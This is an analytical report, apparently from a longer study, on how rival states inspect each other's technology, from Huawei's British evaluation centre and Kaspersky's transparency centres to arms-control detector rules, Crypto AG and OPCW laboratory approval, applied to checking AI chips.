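Ordinary builds of the same source code seldom match. A compiler may write the current time or a folder name from the programmer's computer into the file, or process its inputs in a different order each time. One changed bit produces a different digest, so an inspector who gets a mismatch has to examine the differences to learn whether a timestamp or a backdoor caused them. The British centre aimed for a less strict standard, binary equivalence, under which the two files had to be equivalent but did not have to be identical.

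The earlier calculation for laboratories shows how much the gap matters. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and inspectors who read the right code find a backdoor 60% of the time. If a dishonest vendor leaves the backdoor out of the inspected code three times in four, the inspectors' chance of finding it falls to 0.25 × 60%, or 15%. A pass then lowers the estimate from 10% to only 8.6%, compared with 4.3% with a reproducible build. Even if inspectors found 90% of the backdoors in the code they read, the estimate would still be 7.9%.

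A binary that inspectors rebuild from source can match the vendor's exactly and still contain a backdoor. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a doctored compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Anyone who rebuilt the program with that compiler would get the same bad binary as the vendor. Inspectors therefore have to examine the build tools as well, or check the result with independent tools.

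### The board's findings year by year

In 2015 the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. The board's *Annual Report 2016* reached the same conclusion, although Huawei's code was still below good industry practice and widely available scanning tools had found some of the flaws. The centre's first work on binary equivalence showed promise.

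The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeated the favourable conclusion, but by then two serious problems had come to light. Huawei had been sending the centre only part of its source code, and it could not produce a consistent binary when it built the same product repeatedly. According to the board's *Annual Report 2018*, Huawei had sent all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more than the old one. The board did not publish how much had been missing. The board now offered only "limited assurance". The inspectors and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ now in charge, had asked Huawei to analyse four products in a trial of binary equivalence. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the inspectors could rebuild one of them. The board expected the rest of Huawei's products in Britain to follow by the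 middle of 2020.

A year later the trial had almost stalled. No operator could install the one repeatable build, because it depended on versions of other software that British networks did not have. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, the centre traced the trouble to the way Huawei compiled its software. The build computers held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different output from the same input. The centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning the whole process would be better. Britain had first asked Huawei in 2010 to manage its software versions properly. In 2016 the centre had listed many of the same problems, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

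The source code was also poor. One release of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The inspectors also found places where programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the call look safe to anyone reading the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. A dishonest vendor could use the same trick to hide a backdoor.

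The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* noted only limited progress. It also disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board welcomed progress on binary equivalence but saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. By then, Huawei had promised binary equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, Capacity Media reported.

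| Report | Evaluations completed in the previous year | Overall judgement | Link between source code and binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 product, 4 solution | Risks sufficiently mitigated | First tools developed |
| 2016 | 10 product, 4 solution | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Early work promising |
| 2018 | 27 product, 3 solution | Limited assurance | One of four trial products rebuilt |
| 2019 | 39 product, 3 solution | Limited assurance | Rebuilt version unusable in Britain; other trials unfinished |
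| 2020 | 42 product, 4 solution | Limited assurance | Five further studies by the centre |
| 2021 | 24 product, 5 solution | No overall improvement in quality | Progress, and a promise covering new releases |

### What the centre could and could not assure

The centre was good at finding accidental flaws. In 2015 it found three vulnerabilities that required changes to equipment in live use. In 2018 alone it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators, who could then protect their networks. The NCSC came to know Huawei's equipment so well that it believed it could tell the company how to repair it in an emergency. In response to the criticism, Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, although the board had not yet seen a detailed plan.

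The board's criticisms are also unusually credible because its members, including Huawei executives, unanimously agreed to every report. Huawei had strong reason to resist a statement that its software was badly made, and after agreeing to one it could hardly claim that the British had invented the problem.

It was harder to tell whether the equipment contained a deliberate backdoor. Huawei (2019) claimed that the board's report that year confirmed there were none. The board had written only that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it had found. The board could not rule out backdoors, because nobody could show that the inspected source code matched the software in British networks. The inspectors did examine some binaries directly, which is slower and more difficult than reading source code but does not depend on the vendor's honesty about how it compiled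 them.

Their knowledge was also of limited use for new equipment, because Huawei's teams worked so differently that the NCSC could not assume that what it had learned about one product applied to another. The centre also still depended on Huawei's cooperation. In 2020, while Parliament was preparing to consider a law that would let ministers restrict the company, a contractual dispute limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Huawei was also late renewing the letter that guaranteed the centre's independence. The HCSEC Oversight Board still considered the centre independent, but a vendor that is losing a market has less reason to cooperate with its inspectors.

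### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the government decided to classify Huawei as a high-risk vendor. Operators would exclude it from the most sensitive parts of their 5G networks but could buy up to 35% of the remaining equipment from it. In July Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

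Dowden's stated reason was an American rule from May 2020 that prevented Huawei from using American technology to design and manufacture its chips. Huawei would have to find new components and design tools, and the NCSC no longer thought it could guarantee the security of future products. This is plausible, because the inspectors' knowledge was of particular equipment and would have lost much of its value if the components changed. Politics also played a part. Washington had pressed Britain for months to exclude Huawei, and a group of Conservative MPs had rebelled over the January decision. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no input into either decision.

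No published finding by the centre triggered the ban, and the government did not announce that anyone had discovered a backdoor. It gave operators seven years to remove the equipment, which suggests that ministers thought the risk manageable in the meantime. Years of inspection may have helped make that delay acceptable.

### Russian demands to read Western source code

Russia took a less elaborate approach. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Russian authorities were asking Western companies to show them the source code of firewalls, antivirus software and similar products before allowing the products to be sold. The FSB reviewed the code of 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and then 28 in three years. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee agreed to such reviews, usually in a supervised room from which reviewers could not take any code. Symantec, an American maker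 of security software, withdrew in 2016 because it thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian state. Its competitor Trend Micro refused to allow a review of a product used by the American armed forces.

The most controversial review was of ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise product that the Pentagon used to spot intruders in its networks. Echelon, a Moscow company with ties to the Russian military, did the review. Echelon's head told Reuters that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the vendor and getting its permission. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that it had supervised the work at its own site outside Russia and that no code had left the site.

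Supervision of this kind can stop a reviewer from copying a program, but the reviewer can still remember a flaw, and one badly written function can be enough to let an attacker in. Reuters found no case in which a review had led to an attack. Attackers can also find flaws by studying the binaries that vendors sell, but source code makes the search much faster. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose certain reviews of their code by foreign governments.

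The Russian reviewers also learned less than the British. A visitor who spends a few weeks in a reading room cannot follow hundreds of changes over several years, and is unlikely to discover that the vendor has handed over only part of the code. Even with a permanent staff and a laboratory full of Huawei's equipment, the British centre took about seven years to establish this.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

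Some vendors have opened inspection centres without a government demanding one. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has tested the idea most thoroughly. In September 2017 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Kaspersky's software, and Congress soon extended the ban by law. Kaspersky responded with a plan to open transparency centres where governments and customers could read its source code. The first opened in Zurich in November 2018, and others followed on several continents, including one in Massachusetts in 2022. Visitors could also examine software updates and the rules the software used to recognise threats. They could check that the source code produced the programs Kaspersky distributed, which was more than Huawei had been able to deliver in Britain.

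Despite all this, in June 2024 the Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky's software in the United States from July and updates from the end of September. It concluded that no measure short of a ban would be enough.

Antivirus software needs wide access to a computer, sends suspicious files to its maker for analysis and installs updates many times a day. Anyone who controls the maker can use these ordinary functions, without any hidden one, to steal files or install malicious code, and the department thought the Russian government could compel Kaspersky to do so. In 2014 Kaspersky's software uploaded secret American hacking tools from a home computer because it correctly recognised them as malware. Kaspersky said it deleted them and gave no copies to anyone. A visitor to Zurich could have confirmed that the software uploads suspicious files, but not what happened to them afterwards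 or what an update would contain the following year.

Kaspersky's centres failed because they answered questions about code while the Commerce Department was worried about who might give the company orders, not because their technical work was poor. Germany's BSI took a similar view in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it advised against using Kaspersky's antivirus software but alleged no particular flaw in it. Britain's Huawei centre had offered more than Kaspersky's, since British employees worked there all year and the NCSC chose what they examined, but it could not settle who might give Huawei orders either.

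### If China inspected Nvidia's chips

Suppose Nvidia set up a centre in Shanghai on the British model. Nvidia would pay the staff, the Chinese authorities would vet them, and a board with members from both sides would publish an annual report. The inspectors would receive the firmware's source code and the chip's design files.

China would gain most from inspecting the firmware. Its inspectors would probably find accidental flaws and could search for a command that shut the chip down or reported what it was computing. If the build were reproducible, they could compare the digest of the firmware they had read with the one a chip signs during remote attestation. China could then require its data centres to run only inspected versions. This would also protect them against a malicious update, though urgent fixes would have to wait for inspection. Nvidia sells far fewer models than Huawei sold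 in Britain, so a staff of 40 could examine each in more depth.

This chain depends on the hardware. A chip with a compromised root of trust could report the approved digest while running other code, and inspectors cannot check a chip by recompiling it, as they can a program. They would have to trust that the factory had followed the design files, or rely on physical checks for altered circuits. The centre also could not guarantee continued supply, which China's reviewers of foreign products look for.

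Nvidia would risk more than Huawei did. Britain had no company that competed with Huawei in mobile networks, whereas Nvidia's Chinese competitors include Huawei and Cambricon. An engineer who left the centre for either company could take years of knowledge about how Nvidia solves difficult problems. Nvidia also depends on designs and manufacturing information that belong to other companies, and its confidentiality agreements with them could prevent inspectors from examining part of the chip. Darroch feared that Huawei's agreements with its suppliers would have the same effect.

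The US government would worry about its own networks as well as Nvidia's secrets, since the inspectors could find flaws in chips that American agencies also use and not report them. The inspectors would also learn how the location check works. Under American export rules, showing controlled chip technology to a foreign national counts as an export, so Washington could prevent the inspection by refusing a licence.

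Nvidia could reduce the losses by opening only the root of trust, the start-up firmware and the parts that communicate with the outside. These contain fewer of its commercial secrets than the circuits that do the calculations. But China would have to accept that the closed part might contain a hidden function. The open part would also be the one that someone trying to defeat the location check would most want to see.

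## Inspection equipment examined by both sides under arms control treaties

Under nuclear arms control treaties, American and Soviet officials examined the same inspection equipment, each side looking for what the other might have hidden in it. These examinations began in the late 1980s and continued, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union, until inspections under the last of the treaties stopped in 2020. Neither side had to trust a certificate from the other's laboratory, because each did its own examination and could keep out equipment it did not trust. Britain's inspectors and Kaspersky's visitors, by contrast, examined a rival's product on terms that the vendor had accepted.

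### A detector beside a warhead

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so they place a detector next to the container. A good detector records a spectrum, which is a count of the gamma rays at each energy. A specialist can use the spectrum to work out the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, and perhaps something about the materials around them. The host cannot let a foreign inspector see this information. If the inspector comes from a state without nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the host to help that state learn how to build such weapons.

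Each side has reason to distrust a detector supplied by the other. If the host supplies it, the inspectors fear that it will report plutonium whatever the container holds, perhaps when somebody presses a hidden switch. If the inspectors supply it, the host fears that it will store or transmit the spectrum.

Specialists on both sides have therefore worked on the information barrier, a combination of equipment and rules that lets a detector take a full measurement but shows the inspectors only an agreed yes or no. A computer in a shielded box reads the spectrum and calculates, for example, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. It checks whether the ratio is within an agreed limit for weapons plutonium, such as 0.1, and whether the estimated mass reaches an agreed minimum, such as 2 kilograms. A green light comes on if the object passes both tests, and a red light if it doesn't. From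 a green light, the inspectors learn that the object contains at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, but not the exact amount. Switching off the power erases the computer's memory.

The barrier reassures the host but gives the inspectors more reason to fear being deceived. A physicist who saw the spectrum might notice that it was fake, but a green light looks the same whether or not the device is rigged. The inspectors therefore have to examine the device itself before they can trust it. But the host will not let them take away a detector that has just measured a real warhead, because traces of the spectrum might remain in it. The inspectors also cannot rely on what they find in a detector that the host has kept for a month.

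### Random selection

One solution is to make several copies of a device and let the distrustful side choose among them. Suppose the host supplies ten detectors that should be identical. The inspectors pick one to use on the warhead and five others to take home and dismantle. Those five never go near a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

If the host has rigged one detector, it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the inspectors have a 50% chance of dismantling it and a 10% chance of using it. In the remaining 40% of cases, it is among the four that nobody touches. A host that kept trying with fresh batches would have a five in six chance of being caught before it succeeded, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) is about 0.83.

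Rigging more detectors does not help the host. If it rigs k of them, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged one and dismantle only honest ones is

P = (k/10) × C(10 − k, 5) / C(9, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n.

| Rigged detectors | Inspectors dismantle at least one | Inspectors use a rigged one and find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 8.9% |
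| 3 | 92% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Dismantling more detectors would not reduce the 10% in the first row, which depends only on how many detectors the inspectors can choose from. But it would raise the host's risk of being caught and stop the host from rigging all ten.

These figures assume that experts always recognise a rigged detector once they take it apart. If they noticed only 60% of the time, they would catch a single rigged detector in 30% of cases instead of 50%. Random selection also does not help against a flaw in the common design, because every copy would have the flaw and still match the drawings.

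### Neutron detectors under the INF Treaty

The treaties that came into force used simpler instruments. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, but could keep a longer-range missile, the SS-25, which carried one. Both travelled in sealed canisters, and American negotiators feared that a canister declared to hold an SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts that the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons outside the canister, where three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

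The two governments settled the details in December 1989 in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The inspecting side had to bring three detectors, and the host chose one and bought it. The host then had 30 days to study it and say whether the inspectors could use that model. It could also spend up to five days partly dismantling the other two, as long as it did no damage and the inspecting side was present. Afterwards the inspectors could test whether the detectors still worked. The detectors then went into tamper-proof containers supplied by the inspecting side, in a store that needed keys from both sides. Arriving inspectors had up to four hours to check the containers and the detectors.

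The Soviets, as hosts, could choose which of the three detectors to buy. This was a modest form of random selection. If the Americans had hidden a recorder in one detector, the Soviets would have had a one-in-three chance of buying it, and could then have taken it apart completely. If they had bought a different one, they would have had to find the recorder by less destructive methods.

At the missile base, the inspectors compared their readings with benchmarks that an American team had taken in the summer of 1989 at one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, where Soviet escorts confirmed the data. A missile passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Even if every missile passed, the host had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice at the end of the visit, so a state that had fooled the detector could still be caught.

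Both sides saw and kept the neutron readings, with no automatic information barrier. The readings presumably revealed much less about a warhead's design than a gamma-ray spectrum would have.

A host could exclude a piece of equipment without proving that its suspicions were correct. If the escorts thought that the item was not on the agreed list, or could do something unconnected with the inspection, the inspectors' leader could explain what it was for. If the escorts were still unconvinced, the item went back to the aircraft or into locked storage, and the inspectors had to work without it. The leaders of the inspectors and the escorts each wrote down their views and sent both versions home. If the inspectors lacked working equipment for measuring or weighing a container, through no fault of the host, the host did not have to prove in some other way that there was no banned missile inside.

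A simpler safeguard was possible for basic measurements such as weight. When the two sides weighed a missile by hanging it from a load cell (an electronic scale), the host could attach its own load cell to the same chain. Both carried the same missile, so their readings would have differed if either had been rigged.

### CargoScan at Votkinsk

The hardest dispute concerned CargoScan, an American X-ray machine large enough to scan a railway wagon. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and watched what left through its gate. The factory assembled SS-25s, and the inspectors were to use CargoScan to make sure that no SS-20s came out in the same kind of canister.

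A full X-ray of an SS-25 would have shown the Americans much more than they needed. The memorandum therefore limited the image to the missile's second stage, which was 307 centimetres long, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that length, the image showed only strips along the top and bottom and excluded a band 139 centimetres wide through the middle. The strips showed where the casing began to curve, so the inspectors could measure the stage without seeing inside the motor.

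Both sides helped enforce this limit. The Soviets marked the wagon to show where the beam should go on and off, confirmed the height of the X-ray sensors, and could put a shield in front of the parts the Americans were not supposed to see. They also attached small radiation detectors to the wagon, inside and outside the permitted zone. Before each scan, the two sides checked that these read zero, then chose two at random and exposed them to a known dose to test them. The Soviets could measure the power of the beam with their own instruments, and the Americans could not switch it on without telling them. If an image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, then scan the wagon again.

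If CargoScan failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets or some outside event had caused the failure. This rule stopped the Americans from holding up the factory with a broken machine, and the exception removed the Soviets' incentive to break it.

The agreed specification listed the X-ray source's model, ray energy and pulse length, but the two sides still quarrelled over whether the finished CargoScan installation was ready. In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised concerns about storing images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the system. On 1 March a wagon carrying a missile arrived at the gate and the Americans asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet accepted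 that CargoScan was operational. The wagon waited in a building under American observation until 9 March, when the Soviets removed it unscanned. Two more missiles followed the same day.

US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The *Los Angeles Times (1990)* reported that this was believed to be the highest-level complaint ever made about the treaty, although it arose from a narrow technical dispute. The administration worried that conservative critics would use the episode against the new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum required. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles.

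Lifflander (2015) also describes the "Votkinsk missile crisis" as a disagreement over whether the scanning machine was ready, and the facts support this better than the idea that the Soviets were smuggling out SS-20s. The Soviets opened the first missile's canister when the Americans asked, and accepted scans within weeks. Their question about magnetic tape was also sensible, because a tape could keep an image that the machine should have erased. But the memorandum had not made anyone responsible for declaring that the installed machine met the specification, so the disagreement at the factory gate reached the two countries' foreign ministers.

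### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, reused much of the INF procedure for detectors. The *US State Department's Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* requires the inspecting side to send one sample of each item, which the host may buy or examine. The host again has 30 days to answer, and no other detectors may enter the country until it agrees. Because the inspecting side picks the sample, the host loses the choice it had under the INF Treaty. It can still examine every set that arrives later, for up to five days. Up to three sets stay in storage at each point of entry, and the inspectors choose which to use.

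START also changed who took the reading. The inspectors supplied the detector and chose up to four points on a cruise missile or its container, but the host's escort positioned the detector and operated it while they watched. The purpose was to show that a missile declared non-nuclear really was. The escort first measured the background radiation twice and took the average, B. The missile passed if its average reading at each point was no higher than

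B + 4√B

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Neutron counts fluctuate at random, and this margin is wide enough that a harmless missile would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

A host could try to widen the margin by measuring the background in a place with high natural radiation. The rules therefore required another location if the background count, B, exceeded 450, which kept the margin below 85. If the inspectors suspected that a container blocked neutrons, the escort put a radioactive source inside it and measured how much of the source's radiation got out. The inspectors also tested the detector with a source, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15% of the laboratory's figure.

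According to the US State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspected side supplied each team with two satellite receivers, which calculate a position from satellite signals. A state that supplies the receiver could in principle make it report the wrong location, much as a chip vendor could falsify a location check. But missile silos do not move, so the inspecting side could compare the reading with its own satellite photographs.

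START's list of equipment for monitoring factories, in the *US State Department's Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, included data authentication devices, which are meant to show that data came from the right instrument and was not altered. Under the INF Treaty, either side could add such devices later, but only after both had agreed on their characteristics. The detector rules came from an agreement of START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, a standing body of the treaty's five parties (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine). The parties could therefore revise technical rules without negotiating another treaty.

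New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, gave the host's equipment a larger role. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the two states had to try to agree on using the host's detectors, and would use the inspecting side's if they failed. In that case, the host could examine each set for up to eight hours, compared with five days under START. The host also decided whether to use detectors when showing that an object on a missile was not a warhead, but it had to satisfy the inspectors either way.

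Once a model was listed in the annex, it was presumed to have no capabilities unrelated to the inspection. The host could still check individual devices and challenge any of them on the grounds that it had been modified.

Both START treaties avoided the hardest part of the warhead problem because inspectors measured objects declared not to be warheads. Such objects hold no warhead secrets, so the inspectors could see the actual radiation counts. Automatic information barriers were built for trials, but none of these treaties used one.

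### Information barriers in trials

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to confirm that plutonium removed from American and Russian weapons was not put back into weapons, even while it was still in classified shapes. Many of the agency's staff come from countries without nuclear weapons, so an information barrier was essential.

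The participants favoured measuring a few agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium, the ratio of its isotopes and a minimum mass. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian specialists, using a real weapon component. The initiative ended in 2002 with much of the technical and legal groundwork done, but neither state signed an agreement to put it into practice. Russian specialists at Sarov demonstrated a related system to American colleagues in 2009.

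These trials showed that a machine could turn a secret measurement into a red or green light, but they provided much less evidence about whether inspectors should believe the light. A host would prefer to build any electronics that go near its weapons itself, and the IAEA would then have to find any hidden switch in equipment that the host's best weapons laboratory had designed. A green light would also not prove that the object came from a weapon, since any piece of plutonium with the right properties would pass.

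In an initiative that began in 2007, scientists from Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, designed the barrier together. They agreed on the requirements and developed a simple gamma-ray detector with red and green lights. Under joint design, each side knows why every part is there and can look for a flaw common to all copies, which random selection does not guard against. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, British specialists played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium, so the exercise put no real weapon secrets at risk.

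The participants could learn from the trial whether the procedure was workable and where people misunderstood each other. Because they were allies, however, neither team had a reason to spend years designing a hidden switch. American and Soviet inspectors at Votkinsk used cruder equipment, but the two sides were truly suspicious of each other.

### Certifying aircraft under the Open Skies Treaty

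The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The treaty limits how much detail the cameras may show, to 30 centimetres for ordinary photographs. Before an aircraft goes into service, experts from the member states jointly examine it and its sensors on the ground, then test the sensors in flight over targets of known size.

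Because detail gets worse with height, the tests determine how low the aircraft may fly. In simplified form,

minimum height = test height × 30 / (resolution in centimetres at the test height)

so a camera that can distinguish details of 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres has to stay at or above 1,500 metres. The sensors must be of a kind that all members can buy. The state below the flight path may also inspect the aircraft again when it arrives, put its own monitors on board and receive a copy of the pictures. It can even insist that the visitors use its own aircraft.

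In September 2018, Russia presented a new aircraft with digital cameras, the Tu-214ON, for examination near Moscow. Specialists from more than 20 countries took part, but the American delegation refused to sign the approval. Russian officials complained that it had given no proper explanation. The United States approved the aircraft later that month.

American military officers and members of Congress had objected to Russia's digital cameras for years, partly because they expected the cameras to collect better intelligence than film. No technical fault that could explain the refusal became public, and a serious one would have been difficult to correct in so short a time. Politics is therefore the more likely reason, although the American government may have had undisclosed technical questions. The procedure required every participant's approval, so no state could be outvoted, but any state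 could delay a certificate for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

| Arrangement | Who supplied the equipment | Who examined it | What happened on disagreement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF neutron detectors | Inspecting state | Host, which bought one of three | The detector stayed out, and both sides reported to their governments | Treaty in force 1988–2019 |
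| CargoScan | United States | Soviet Union, which also watched it operate | The two governments sent experts to the factory | Treaty in force 1988–2019 |
| START detectors | Inspecting state | Host | Without the host's permission, the model could not enter | Treaty in force 1994–2009 |
| New START detectors | Host if both agreed, otherwise the inspecting state | The other side | The inspecting state's detectors replaced the host's, if the host permitted the model | Treaty in force 2011–2026 |
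| Trilateral Initiative | Mainly the host, in the plans | Host and IAEA | Never tested in a real inspection | Trials only |
| UK–Norway Initiative | Joint design | Both | Never tested between rivals | Trials only |
| Open Skies aircraft | Member state presenting the aircraft | Experts from the members | No certificate until all approved | Treaty in force since 2002 |

### The terms for examiners

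None of the bilateral treaties that came into force required either side to accept a neutral laboratory's opinion. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, relies on laboratories in many countries to analyse samples. American and Russian examiners worked openly for their own governments and were not presented as impartial. The rules limited what a suspicious examiner could do to the other side's equipment and what a dishonest supplier could do after the examination.

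Examiners could take a detector partly apart but not damage it, and the owner watched them and tested it afterward. Deadlines ranged from 30 days for a new model to eight hours for a single set under New START. Without such limits, a host could have blocked inspections by examining the equipment indefinitely. The host could object only to functions unconnected with the inspection, but this restriction was weak because the host judged its own objections.

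For equipment that stayed at a factory, such as CargoScan, examination continued after delivery. The inspecting side sent an inventory ten days before delivery, and officials from both sides checked the seals and signed for the contents. The inspecting side also had to give the host any drawings and manuals before using them in the work. The host could watch the installation, testing and operation. If it was established at any point that the equipment could do something other than its intended task, the inspectors had to stop using it and remove it from the country.

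New START also allowed a host to reject a proposed inspector only for specific reasons, such as a criminal indictment, an earlier expulsion or a previous breach of the rules. A host could not reject someone for being highly skilled. In return, inspectors could not publish what they had learned without both governments' consent, even after they left the service.

### Where AI chips differ

An arms inspector's detector is separate from the missile, so the host can examine the detector, lock it away and switch it off between visits. A location check inside an AI chip is more like a detector that the manufacturer built into the missile. It works all year, and the host cannot return it to the inspectors without losing the chip.

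AI chips are also far more complicated. One of the computers on the approved equipment list for Votkinsk had 512 kilobytes of memory, and the neutron detectors mainly counted particles. An H200 has 80 billion transistors. Nobody could learn much about its circuits in eight hours, or even five days, by partly dismantling it without damaging it.

Examiners under arms control treaties had far less equipment to check than chip evaluators would. Under New START, each country had two points of entry with at most three sets of detectors at each, so one side's examiners had at most six sets to check. A single team that spent eight hours on each of the about 600,000 H200 chips held up in Hong Kong would need nearly 550 years, working day and night, so states would have to examine only a sample.

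Software updates would cause trouble more often than they did in arms control. Inspectors at Votkinsk could replace a broken part with a similar one without amending the memorandum, if both sides agreed at the time. That works for a printer or a camera, but a host that waited 30 days for its examiners to approve an urgent firmware fix would leave its data centres exposed.

The neutron detectors contained few valuable commercial secrets, so the United States could let the Soviet Union buy one and take it apart. Nvidia's designs are worth far more. Members of the Open Skies Treaty use only cameras that anyone can buy, but Nvidia could not protect its designs by limiting itself to widely available parts.

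Harack and colleagues propose a design that would restore some of the old separation, and they think it could let states verify rules on AI development within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a mutually verified data centre, where both sides could run checks on confidential data without revealing it. A small device with one job would be much easier for examiners to understand than an AI chip, and its designers would be freer to publish the plans. They could also make spare copies and let the other side choose which to dismantle. But the device could detect only what is observable from outside the chip, and the shared data centre would need processors that both sides trusted.

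## Third countries and international laboratory networks

A vendor of AI chips may never give a rival government as much access as American and Soviet examiners had to each other's detectors. In that case, the two sides could hire a laboratory in a neutral country to examine the chips, or set up an international body with its own staff to do it. They could also send samples to a network of national laboratories, including their own, that have all passed the same tests.

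### Crypto AG

A neutral country is the simplest choice, but Crypto AG is the main warning against relying on one. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly took it over. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on a classified CIA history, describes how the agencies weakened the machines' encryption, supervised hiring and chose which countries to sell to. At times in the 1980s, the company's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

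Very few employees of the Swiss company Crypto AG knew that its cipher machines had been deliberately weakened. In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had repaired the weaknesses in Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who did not know about the weaknesses.

According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary committee, Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned from autumn 1993 onwards that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service collected technical details of the machines so that it could read messages encrypted on them too, later with American consent, and withheld this from successive defence ministers. The federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to give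 up without establishing who owned it.

The committee considered the cooperation legal. In 2020, Swiss law still allowed Swiss intelligence and a foreign agency to jointly use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. If Switzerland offered to host a private laboratory for AI chips, China would have good reason to ask first that the laboratory be exempted from that law.

The Crypto AG case proves that intelligence agencies can take control of a vendor in a neutral country, and that the neutral government may cooperate, but not that every neutral evaluator is compromised. Crypto AG designed and built its machines, so its owners could put a weakness into any of them. A laboratory can only hide or leak a weakness that is already there, and a second laboratory may find one that the first hid. We also can't tell from one exposed case how often this happens, because successful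 operations stay secret.

Independent examination may have helped protect the Swiss authorities from weak machines. The committee assumes that Crypto AG never supplied them with any, and it thought it important that they could test what they bought and influence the design. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves by never becoming customers, because they suspected the company's Western ties. China could avoid American AI chips in the same way, but it would have to do without the best chips.

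Even an honest laboratory in a neutral country would depend on the rivals. It could study Nvidia's designs only if Washington licensed their export, and Washington could withdraw the licence after an unwelcome finding. China could threaten the country's trade.

### How the OPCW approves laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not limit itself to neutral laboratories. It sends samples that need off-site analysis to national laboratories it has approved, called designated laboratories. Most of these belong to armed forces or defence ministries.

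According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), 29 laboratories in 24 states were designated as of March 2026. To qualify, a laboratory must be accredited under the international standard for test laboratories to analyse chemical warfare agents. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, which the OPCW grades from A to D, and have earned at least two As and a B in the last three it took.

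A designated laboratory normally has to take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension in March. Judging by their grades, the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

| State | Designated laboratory | Last three grades |
|---|---|---|
| China | Research Institute of Chemical Defence | A, A, A |
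| China | Academy of Military Medical Sciences | A, A, A |
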